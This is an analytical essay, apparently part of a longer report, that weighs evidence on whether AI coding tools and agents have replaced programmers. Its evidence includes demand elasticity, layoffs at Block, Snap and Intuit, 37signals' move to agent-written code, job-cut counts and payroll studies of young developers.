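James Bessen, an economist who studies technology and jobs, thinks demand for software has been elastic for decades. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), he calculates that US software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3 percent a year. Output per developer grew more slowly, by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, so the number of developers rose. Bessen sees no reason why a further 50 percent gain in productivity would have a different effect.

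These figures don't measure the elasticity, because people would have bought more software even if its price had stayed the same. Incomes rose, and smartphones created new uses for it. If falling prices caused all the growth, and prices fell in line with output per developer, the elasticity would be slightly above 2. If five of the 9.3 percentage points of growth would have happened anyway, the elasticity would be about 1, and if six would have, about 0.8. The past growth in jobs is therefore compatible with either elastic or inelastic demand. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) likewise treats how much demand responds to cheaper software as an open empirical question.

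The elasticity can also fall over time. Bessen's example is cloth, whose price fell dramatically in the 19th century. People bought so much more of it that textile employment grew for decades, until their closets were full by the mid-20th century. Fortune (2026) gives the example of accounting software, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the wider accounting industry grew. The clients of Dana's employer may already have all the payroll processing they need, since a client who gets one correct payroll a month won't order a second just because it is cheaper. But they might want reports that nobody could previously afford to build.

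Demand for software may also grow without creating more work for programmers. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, argues that many of the new programs will come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who build their own and would never have hired a developer. Schmidt also thinks companies lack good ideas more than they lack developers. It is too early to say how much professional work people who build their own software will take over, because many may abandon what they build. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) therefore recommends measuring whether people keep using and maintaining their programs, instead of just counting new projects.

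Companies could also give the extra work to agents. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI can fill new posts as well as existing ones. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, even though the simple formula predicts more jobs. The rise was only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), cheaper work raises demand for an occupation if customers respond strongly to lower prices and technology can't easily substitute for the people in it. If agents could do programmers' whole jobs, even a huge rise in demand for software would not require more programmers.

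Some of the best evidence on how these effects balance comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub. Firms tended to adopt Copilot during regular contract reviews, which they had scheduled before Copilot existed, so comparing firms with earlier and later reviews is close to an experiment. After a year, adoption had cut technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, with no detectable change in the total number of technical workers.

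The hiring result suggests that Copilot didn't increase these firms' demand for software enough to offset the labour it saved, at least in the first year. But new projects take time to start, and workers these firms didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere. The data also end in June 2025, before current agents were released.

### A forecast from 2023

Jonathan Mann, a professional forecaster, predicted in *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* (Asterisk magazine, June 2023) how employment in US computer and mathematical occupations would change between 2023 and 2025. He had to guess the elasticity for this forecast.

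Mann expected LLMs to make developers about 25 percent more productive, so four could do the work of five and each unit of work would cost 20 percent less. Estimates of the elasticity of demand for labour in general ranged from 0.15 to 0.7, and Mann chose 0.25 for developers. A 20 percent fall in cost would then raise demand by 5 percent in the long run. Mann expected a rise of only 1 percent by 2025, assuming that 55 percent of developers would be using LLMs for most of their programming and that businesses would have made 35 percent of the necessary adjustments.

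| Component | Forecast effect on jobs by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Growth without LLMs | +4% |
| New industries based on LLMs | +3.5% |
| More demand in existing industries | +1% |
| Jobs lost to LLMs | −3% |
| Total | +5.5% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,177,400 jobs in these occupations in May 2023 and 5,260,110 in May 2025, a rise of 1.6 percent. Mann was right that employment would grow but overestimated the 2025 figure by about 200,000 jobs.

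Mann's forecast was positive because Mann expected employment to grow anyway and LLMs to create new industries. The low elasticity wasn't the reason, since with A = 1.25 and e = 0.25, the formula gives 15 percent fewer programmers in the long run.

The outcome doesn't show which part of the forecast was wrong. If Mann was right about the effects of LLMs, employment would hardly have grown without them, but if Mann was right that it would have grown by 4 percent, LLMs reduced it by a little over 2 percent. Software developers and computer programmers together held only about a third of the jobs in these figures, which also cover many people who don't write software for a living, such as computer support staff. Two of the six rounds of survey data behind the 2025 estimate date from May 2023 or earlier, so the estimate may lag behind changes in the kinds of workers companies employ.

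## Have companies replaced programmers with models?

The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study hired fewer technical workers after adopting Copilot, but a fall in hiring doesn't show that a model took over anyone's job. To show that, a company would have to say which job ended, who or what has done the work since, how good the work has been and how long the arrangement has lasted.

Companies rarely publish any of this. They usually announce how many jobs they are cutting and give a reason. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, and Lightcast, which collects job advertisements, think employers that cite AI as a reason for job cuts should name the work it will change. That would help, but it wouldn't show who does the work afterwards.

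### Block, Snap and Intuit

In February 2026 Block, the company behind Cash App and Square, announced it would cut about 4,000 of its 10,000 jobs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller, flatter teams possible, and pointed to the improvement in models in late 2025. *Could you operate your company with half the people?* quotes his prediction that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

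Narayanan and Kapoor reject this explanation in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic, and they say it was under massive financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team who turned down a 75 percent raise to stay and left the company, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Takeda could see only part of Block, and the investor's essay that quotes Dorsey describes the companies making cuts as growing modestly rather than in distress. But a company that has hired too many people has a reason to cut jobs whether or not AI can do them. The 4,000 also include every kind of employee, so we can't tell from the total how many programmers left or what happened to their work.

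In April Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason. An activist investor had already been pushing for cost cuts. Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and its shares had fallen by more than 30 percent in 2026. About 150 of the jobs were in various roles in the augmented reality division. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI had driven the cuts, they would have fallen on programmers and other workers exposed to AI across the whole company.

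Journalists also linked AI to job cuts at Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software. The company announced the 3,000 cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing management layers and jobs that mostly involved coordination. His denial is fairly credible, because blaming AI would have been easy and might have pleased investors.

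Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same kind of mismatch in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. They have shown that these companies had other reasons to cut jobs, but not that AI played no part. A company that must save money will look for the jobs it can most easily do without, and those may be programmers' jobs if an agent can do much of the programming. Testing this would require tracking what happens to the programmers' work after they leave, which nobody seems to have done at Block or Snap.

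Critics call it AI washing when an employer attributes job cuts to AI but had other reasons for them. Employers have an obvious motive to do this. Block's shares rose 24 percent after Dorsey's announcement, although investors may have been responding to the lower wage bill rather than to the explanation. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that nine in ten companies preparing supposedly AI-driven layoffs have no mature AI application ready to do the work.

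### Cancelled contracts and hires that never happened

Some less famous cases fit the idea of replacement better. In 虎嗅网's *程序员何处去？* ("Where Can Programmers Go?", 2026), a recruiter says that a large internet company recently dismissed many outsourced workers and that AI was the underlying reason. Contractors are likely candidates to be replaced first, because their work often comes with a specification and a client can end a contract more easily than it can dismiss an employee.

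However, the recruiter couldn't give reliable numbers, and the article doesn't name the company. Outsourced workers at such companies also test software and label data, so some of them may not have been programmers. The same article describes companies replacing permanent staff with outsourced workers while AI replaces some of the outsourced ones. So when a company cuts a permanent job, an outsourced programmer may still be doing the work.

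The article also describes a developer who runs a two-person software business alongside a job at a large technology company. In early 2025 he was sure the business had to hire somebody, but it hired nobody all year and still delivered several times as much as in earlier years. He now gives his agent a client's request, sometimes just a record of their chat, because the agent already has a lot of background information. He is confident he could match a traditional team of 10 to 20 programmers who don't use AI.

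If his account is accurate, the agent has saved a great deal of labour. It also makes some of the decisions, since it can turn a chat into working code without a full specification. But the developer reviews the code, checks its quality and merges it himself, so a programmer is still responsible for the agent's work. The person he didn't hire may have lost an opportunity because of AI, but the agent didn't take over an existing job.

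A small team is weak evidence by itself that models have replaced programmers, because start-ups were already getting smaller before coding agents could do much. *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* reports that the average consumer start-up raising its first large round of funding had fewer than 3.5 employees in 2024, down from 6.4 in 2022. Among customers of Carta, a company that manages start-ups' shares, monthly hiring fell by more than half between January 2022 and January 2024. A founder who hires nobody in 2026 may be using agents instead, but may also be short of money or following the fashion for small teams.

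### 37signals and code that people don't read

37signals, which makes the project management tool Basecamp, has gone further than most software companies in handing its coding to agents. Its co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the popular web framework Ruby on Rails, was for years a prominent defender of writing code by hand. In September 2026 he told the Rails World conference that the company no longer normally wrote code by hand.

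The company had already tried letting people other than programmers direct agents. In 37signals' *AI challenges in software development*, a podcast episode from July, Hansson explains that designers used to need a programmer before they could try out an idea properly, and sometimes waited up to three weeks. With agents, they could build a working version themselves and test it on real data. A couple of times, the company merged the designers' code directly into the product and ended up with technical debt. It then made a rule that a more senior colleague should review any changes to the main code by designers or junior programmers. Sometimes the senior programmer kept the design but threw away all the code and had the feature built again.

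This comes close to testing what the productivity trials left out, an agent directed by somebody who can't program. The designers could get features working, but they couldn't tell when the code would slow the product down, create a security problem or make later changes harder. Designers at a software company probably know more about code than a payroll manager does, so the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace Dana. Hansson also complained that the agents never objected to a request. They would write 700 lines when 35 would do. A good programmer would have suggested a simpler feature that gave the designer most of what they wanted.

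Hansson warned in July that stronger models might change this by the end of the summer. By September, he was telling the conference that people should read code only in exceptional cases, according to Norman in *What About Rails?*. He said he had produced 150,000 lines of code in August, whereas before LLMs he produced about 30,000 a year. 37signals is using agents to rebuild its email service, HEY, partly in Rust, a language Hansson considers too ugly for people to write.

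If programmers no longer have to read the code, one of the main reasons for keeping them is gone. But Hansson still directs the agents using decades of experience in deciding how software should fit together and noticing when it behaves strangely. Norman, who builds applications with Rails, thinks the approach works for small applications and easy problems as long as a person checks the results and sends the agent back when they are wrong. The new HEY is still being built, so nobody has yet had to maintain it for years. 37signals' difficulties in July came from code that had worked when the designers first tried it.

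37signals doesn't appear to have announced any cuts to its programming staff since the September talk, or to have published staffing figures from before and after the change. Even a stable headcount would be hard to interpret, because the company was already adding products without significantly growing its team well before it relied on agents, as it discussed on its podcast *REWORK* in March 2025. It also seems to have used much of the time it saved to take on more work. Its other founder, Jason Fried, said in July that the list of possible projects for a six-week cycle had grown from about six to as many as 20, although some were small.

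Other programmers have made the same change and stayed in work. Croll (2026) reports in *Look at all the things he's not doing* that when Hansson asked an audience of 1,200 who still wrote a substantial amount of code by hand, only five people did. Croll had reviewed and shipped 21 bug fixes the day before writing about the talk. The poll shows that programmers can almost stop writing code by hand and still be programmers. It doesn't rule out that agents have replaced some programmers, because a conference audience leaves out anyone who has lost their job and stopped attending. According to 虎嗅网, Hansson expects programmers to remain valuable but accepts that some companies may need fewer of them.

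### Has anyone hired the programmers back?

If companies replaced programmers too early, some should have started to rehire. The best-known reversal is at Klarna, a Swedish payments company that went back to hiring people for customer service in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Klarna as an example of the risk, but a reversal in customer service is weak evidence about programming.

The lack of well-known cases of companies rehiring programmers after replacing them with AI is only weak evidence that replacement works. A company that praised AI when it cut jobs has no reason to announce that it later brought in contractors. It may also be too soon for such cases to appear, because the errors that build up in software may take longer than ten months to become expensive. Block announced its cuts in February 2026, so even if an agent took over a programmer's job there that month, it can't complete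 two years in the job before February 2028.

Rehiring wouldn't always mean the agent had failed, either. A company might cut ten programmers, find that agents can do the work of eight, and rehire two. It might also hire programmers for a new product. To interpret a reversal, we would need to know whether the new programmers took back the old work.

### What do the counts of AI job cuts measure?

No US government agency counts the jobs AI has eliminated, as International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) points out. The usual substitute is Challenger's monthly count of announced job cuts, which records the reasons employers give. Employers attributed 121,401 cuts to AI between January and October 2026. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports another 20,992 in November, for a year-to-date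 total of 142,393.

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing mandatory notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these notices with a Harvard Business Review survey that asked more than 1,000 executives around the world about job cuts.

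| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, January to November 2025 | Announced US job cuts | 54,694 of 1,170,821 attributed to AI (4.7%) |
| Challenger, January to November 2026 | Announced US job cuts | 142,393 of 692,510 attributed to AI (20.6%) |
| New York notices, to late May 2026 | Workers in mass layoffs | 46 of about 25,000 attributed to AI (0.2%) |
| Executive survey, January 2026 | Executives reporting large cuts | 21% in anticipation of AI, 2% after implementing it |

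None of these sources counts programmers separately. If all 142,393 cuts had been programmers' and developers' jobs, they would have removed about 8 percent of the 1.8 million such jobs in 2024. The real share must be much smaller, because the count covers every occupation. In November, consumer goods companies and insurers were prominent among the employers citing AI. Procter & Gamble, for example, gave AI as one reason for a plan to shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

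That plan also helps explain why the monthly figures vary so much. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The roughly 17-fold rise from October to November can't reflect an equal improvement in AI's ability to replace people. Procter & Gamble is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). One company's four-year plan may therefore account for much of November's total, and the company might never carry it out in full.

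Employers announced 41 percent fewer job cuts, for all reasons combined, in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Dorsey predicted that most companies would follow Block by February 2027, but there is little sign of this in the total so far.

Challenger's count can be misleading even if employers are honest. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" was going to AI. If the payroll company's parent dismissed Luis because its AI bill had exceeded the budget, it could truthfully give AI as the reason, even though no model had taken over his work.

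The New York figure almost certainly understates how often employers elsewhere attribute job losses to AI. At the national rate for 2025, New York employers would have attributed about 1,200 of the 25,000 job losses to AI, rather than 46. Some of this gap may reflect which employers happened to make mass layoffs in New York. But an employer can also gain from mentioning AI to investors, while mentioning it on a government form may only attract unwelcome attention. Employers could therefore be leaving real cases out of the notices, and they could also be inventing cases in their announcements. Small cuts don't require a notice, so the payroll company could replace Dana without filing one.

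Narayanan and Kapoor think the tenfold gap in the executive survey shows that executives are prone to believe misleading stories about AI. That may be right, especially as another 39 percent reported small or moderate cuts in anticipation. But an executive who expects agents to do the work next year might reasonably stop replacing people who leave now. Whether the cuts were foolish depends on what happened afterward, which a single survey can't show. The 2 percent who made large cuts after implementing AI are more relevant to the question of replacement. In a survey of 1,000 people they would be about 20 executives, and researchers could ask their companies which jobs ended and who does the work now.

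### Posts that nobody refills

Suppose Dana retires and the payroll company decides not to advertise the post. Nobody has lost a job, so the company has no layoff to announce and no notice to file. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research suggesting that AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring. Dismissing people costs severance pay, damages morale, and removes the people who know enough about the company to use AI well.

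This is a good reason not to treat layoffs as the main measure of AI's effects, but it also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the New York notices. If employers replace programmers by leaving posts empty, almost none of that replacement would appear in the notices, however common it became. But an empty post may just mean that Luis has taken over Dana's work.

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, is the most careful check on hiring across companies. It examines whether companies and industries that adopted more AI later advertised fewer jobs. Liu and Webber used postings from September 2023 to November 2025 in Lightcast's database, which includes nearly all jobs advertised online. They measured adoption in each industry with a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they use AI, and at each company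 by the share of its earlier job advertisements that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. They checked postings one, three, six and 12 months later because companies may not change their hiring plans as soon as they adopt AI.

Liu and Webber found no sign that job postings fell at companies that adopted AI. Their estimates, which cover more than a million companies, would imply, if read as causal, that adoption raised postings by 0.04 to 0.13 percent over the first six months and had practically no effect after 12 months. They don't claim that AI caused the rise, since companies that invest in AI may have been growing anyway.

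The estimates for the 72 industries are less precise. Seven of the eight estimates were positive, but only one was statistically significant. The six-month estimate for current AI use was slightly negative. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 percent fewer postings to 3 percent more in an industry where 10 percent of businesses use AI than in one where none do. A modest fall in hiring could therefore have gone undetected.

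The study counts all job advertisements together, so it can't show what happened to programmers. If a company replaced ten advertisements for programmers with ten for salespeople, its total would stay the same. Liu and Webber acknowledge this and say only that any large losses in some occupations must have been offset by hiring in others. Their data also end just as developers began handing most of their coding to agents.

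The company-level measure of adoption could also miss replacement, because it identifies adopters by whether they recruit people with AI skills, as companies building their own models might. A company that bought a coding agent so that it would no longer need a programmer might never advertise for such skills. If the payroll company let an agent take over Dana's job, Liu and Webber's method would probably count the company as not having adopted AI.

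## What has happened to programmers' employment?

Liu and Webber counted job advertisements for every kind of work. Data on people who write software show that their number was still growing at the start of 2026, but much more slowly than before 2022.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of computer programmers to fall by 6 percent between 2024 and 2034, a loss of 7,200 jobs. But it expects the number of software developers to rise by 16 percent over the same decade, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. In a newer forecast, the Bureau combines developers with the analysts and testers who check software, and expects the group to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035.

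| Official group | Jobs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 121,200 in 2024 | 6% fewer by 2034 |
| Software developers | 1,693,800 in 2024 | 16% more by 2034 |
| Developers, quality analysts and testers | 1,905,400 in 2025 | 10% more by 2035 |

The Bureau seems to have become less optimistic about developers. It earlier forecast 267,600 more of them in ten years, but now forecasts only 185,400 more jobs in a larger group that also includes analysts and testers. For both forecasts to be right, the number of analysts and testers, now roughly 200,000, would have to fall by about 82,000. The Bureau still calls the growth it expects "much faster than average".

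Job advertisements have fallen much further than jobs. The job site Indeed publishes an index of US software development postings, set to 100 in February 2020. The index peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and recovered to 78.1 by October 2026, which is 28 percent above the low but a third of the peak.

AI is unlikely to explain most of this fall in postings, because roughly two-thirds of it came in 2022 and 2023, about two years before developers began handing most of their coding to agents. Crane and Soto note in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that postings fell by more than half over those two years. Postings have since risen, while agents have become far more capable. But postings don't measure employment directly, and a fall in them may partly mean that people are changing jobs less often.

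### How many coding jobs are missing?

Crane and Soto, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, examined whether the number of coders has grown more slowly since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than it otherwise would have. They chose coders because any effect of AI on jobs should appear there first. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4 percent of US workers, but in early data from Anthropic, more than a third of requests to Claude concerned tasks from those occupations.

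Crane and Soto counted workers as coders if the O*NET database rated the importance of computer programming to their occupation above 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. The database rates most occupations, but not software developers. Crane and Soto estimated a rating from its list of developers' tasks and got only 2.28, because the list barely mentions coding. But many developers in a Census survey had described their duties in words like "write code", so Crane and Soto gave developers a 4. That rating is in tension with the Bureau's statement that writing code is not developers' primary responsibility.

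The resulting group contains ten occupations and about 3.7 percent of US workers. It includes database administrators, physicists and people who run computer-controlled machine tools. Programmers and developers make up only about 45 percent of it, so the results cover a much wider group than the people a coding agent might replace.

Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year. Afterwards it grew by about 1 percent. Some of this slowdown could have happened because the industries that employ coders stopped growing, which would have affected their accountants and salespeople too. To remove that effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept a constant share of the workforce in each industry. The expected growth in a given month is

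s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where s is the share of all coders who work in an industry, and g is the growth of that industry's employment, leaving out the coders themselves. Suppose 60 percent of coders work for software companies and 40 percent for banks. If the software companies' other staff grows by 5 percent and the banks' other staff shrinks by 1 percent, the expected growth in coders is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 percent. If the number of coders actually grows by 1 percent, the missing 1.6 points must come from something that affected coders but not their colleagues.

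Relative to this benchmark, coders' employment growth slowed by 3.2 percentage points a year after November 2022. The slowdown was 3.6 points in industries where more than a tenth of the workers are coders and 3.0 points in the rest, so it wasn't confined to technology companies. Coders had already been falling behind the benchmark by about one point a year before ChatGPT, and the 3.2-point slowdown is in addition to that.

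There were about 5.8 million coders in November 2022. A loss of 3 percent a year for three years leaves 5.8 × 0.97³, or about 5.3 million, which is how Crane and Soto arrive at roughly 500,000 missing jobs.

They also tried the method on occupations whose history economists already know. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, but the number of tellers stayed about the same after 1980. If tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce, their number would have grown greatly, so the method correctly shows a loss specific to tellers. The number of people operating sewing machines fell steadily, but imports were shrinking the whole American textile industry, and they used the method to attribute most of the fall to the industry's decline.

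These tests make the method credible, but the estimate of 3 points is fragile. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. It is also uncertain when the slowdown began. The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, which would fit AI as an explanation, but a formal test for turning points found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released.

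### Why these are not 500,000 replaced people

The number of coders rose after 2022, so most of the missing jobs are ones that employers never created. Crane and Soto expect that most of the people who would have become coders found other work, some of it well suited to their skills, so they don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Somebody who took a management job and now writes code with an agent might program every day, but the statistics would count that person as a manager.

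Even if AI caused the whole gap, it may only have saved labour, with other programmers still responsible for the work. Some employers may also have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, before it had saved them any time.

The history of bank tellers suggests another problem with the figure. Cash machines made it cheaper to run a branch, so banks opened more branches, each with a few tellers. The benchmark counts as missing the extra tellers those branches would once have needed, although many of the branches might never have opened without cash machines. If AI has helped software companies grow in the same way, some of the 500,000 jobs counted as missing would never have existed without AI.

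Wages are weak evidence of whether demand for coders has fallen. A collapse in demand should eventually lower pay, and Crane and Soto saw no break in coders' average pay in 2022. But pay usually adjusts slowly, and hiring fewer beginners raises the average because the remaining workers are more experienced.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

If employers are creating fewer jobs, first-time job seekers should notice it most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a payroll company. Their August revision covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using an earlier estimate of how many of each occupation's tasks an LLM could speed up.

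They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

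Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the 19 percent gap mainly to reduced hiring, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Most of the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 are now too old for the group, so it shrinks unless employers keep hiring newcomers. Suppose the payroll company used to hire a graduate every three years to help Dana, and this year it doesn't. The youngest group then has one fewer worker, though nobody has lost a job.

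The 19 percent also covers other occupations, including accounting and customer service. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) tracks software developers separately. It shows that employment has fallen by more than 20 percent since November 2022 among developers aged 22 to 25, but has risen by more than 20 percent among those aged 41 to 49.

Starting the index in November 2022 suits a study of ChatGPT, but software companies had just been through a hiring boom, so an index that started in 2019 might show a smaller fall. The fall was also well under way before agents became widely useful. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 20 percent decline among the youngest developers, using payroll data up to September 2025.

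Employment of older developers has grown, which would be unlikely if models had replaced most programmers, because older developers are the most expensive to employ. The growth fits better with labour saving, in which an experienced developer uses AI to do what a junior colleague used to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may substitute for the formal knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks, which is most of what beginners have, while complementing what people learn from experience.

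### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Some details in the payroll data point towards AI. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do whole tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The decline was steepest in the states that use Claude most. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

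Differences in education complicate the comparison. The most exposed occupations employ many graduates, whereas no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent of workers with a degree. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a second sample, it shrank from 19 to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

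The smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is better if graduates' jobs suffered because the pandemic disrupted their studies. But if AI is good at exactly the kind of knowledge universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They therefore treat the two estimates as a range.

Exposed occupations had also been on an unusual path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall brought it back to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued for more than three years after that.

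The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, it fell by only 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 6-point fall to a 1-point rise. ADP's clients tend to be large, so some young people may have found jobs at smaller companies that the sample leaves out.

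This discrepancy matters less for programmers because the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, where many of them work. The fall there is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The disagreement comes mostly from education, health care and public administration. A recent change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also explain part of it.

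### Studies that find no clear effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They thought 2026 might be the first year workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect on new graduates to show. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, and compared only the summer months of each year because graduates' unemployment always rises when a new class leaves college.

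Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25. It followed its usual summer pattern and did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

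This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' prospects. It is weaker evidence about programming, because the study covers graduates in every subject, and a computer science graduate working in a shop wouldn't count as unemployed. Comparing with the previous four summers could also miss a gradual decline. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the unemployment rate for new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before.

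Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes work by the Budget Lab at Yale, which looked at workers of all ages and found little relationship between occupations' AI exposure and changes in their total employment. A follow-up that allowed for other differences between the occupations had the same result.

These findings don't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall in those exposed jobs equals about 0.8 percent of all jobs in the sample, which a household survey could easily miss. Null results like Yale's can't rule out a serious loss for a small group, but they are evidence against AI having already eliminated a large share of office work.

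### The same pattern after earlier recessions

Young workers have fallen behind in these jobs before. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared how workers aged 22 to 24 and workers aged 35 to 44 fared after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 in the industries most exposed to AI today. They used official records of private employment in 21 states.

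| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative change | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row compares the ratios in the other rows. In the recent period, young workers' employment fell to 0.87 of its old level in exposed industries and rose to 1.09 in other industries, a ratio of 0.80. For older workers, the figures were 1.02 and 1.07, a ratio of 0.95. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives about 0.84, so young workers' employment in exposed industries was 16 percent lower than it would have been if their ratio had matched that of older workers. The shortfall was almost as large after both earlier recessions,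 long before LLMs were available.

A relative decline of this size therefore doesn't by itself show that AI was the cause. But there was no recession between 2022 and 2025, and when Meng and Chen examined 30 earlier three-year periods outside the 2007–09 recession, the recent decline was well outside the usual range. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs after both recessions. Recently their employment seems to have risen slightly, though that could be due to chance. So something other than an ordinary downturn probably held back young workers' employment, but it may not have been exposure to AI. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned exposure among industries in the same broad sector, about 12 percent of the reassignments produced a difference at least as large as the actual one.

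They found a similar gap in the Current Population Survey, but it appeared later than in the payroll data. Young workers' relative decline in exposed occupations was about 2 percent between November 2022 and June 2025, and about 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. This timing would fit the spread of agents better than the release of ChatGPT. However, the number of young people in exposed occupations had barely changed, and the gap came from growth among everybody else. The gap also shrank to about 2 percent, too little to distinguish from zero, when the researchers gave every combination of occupation and state the same weight.

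Meng and Chen also show why it is hard to establish that reduced hiring caused the decline: the result depends on whether very short jobs are counted. A young worker who starts in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one departure but does not change employment at the end of March. Departures account for most of the recent decline in their data when such jobs are included, while hiring accounts for most of it when they are left out.

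### What else changed in 2022?

Rising interest rates may also have reduced programmers' employment. Rates began to rise in March 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, making it more expensive to pay programmers for products that might not earn money for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, and the estimated decline in young workers' employment hardly changed. The decline also kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall. The test isn't conclusive, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Meng and Chen couldn't rule out interest rates as a cause either.

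Many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Employment at software publishers grew by 8.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 10.4 percent a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then almost stopped growing. Crane and Soto found that employment in the industries with the most coders is now about where one would expect from their earlier growth. Over-hiring is therefore a good explanation for the slump in technology companies as a whole.

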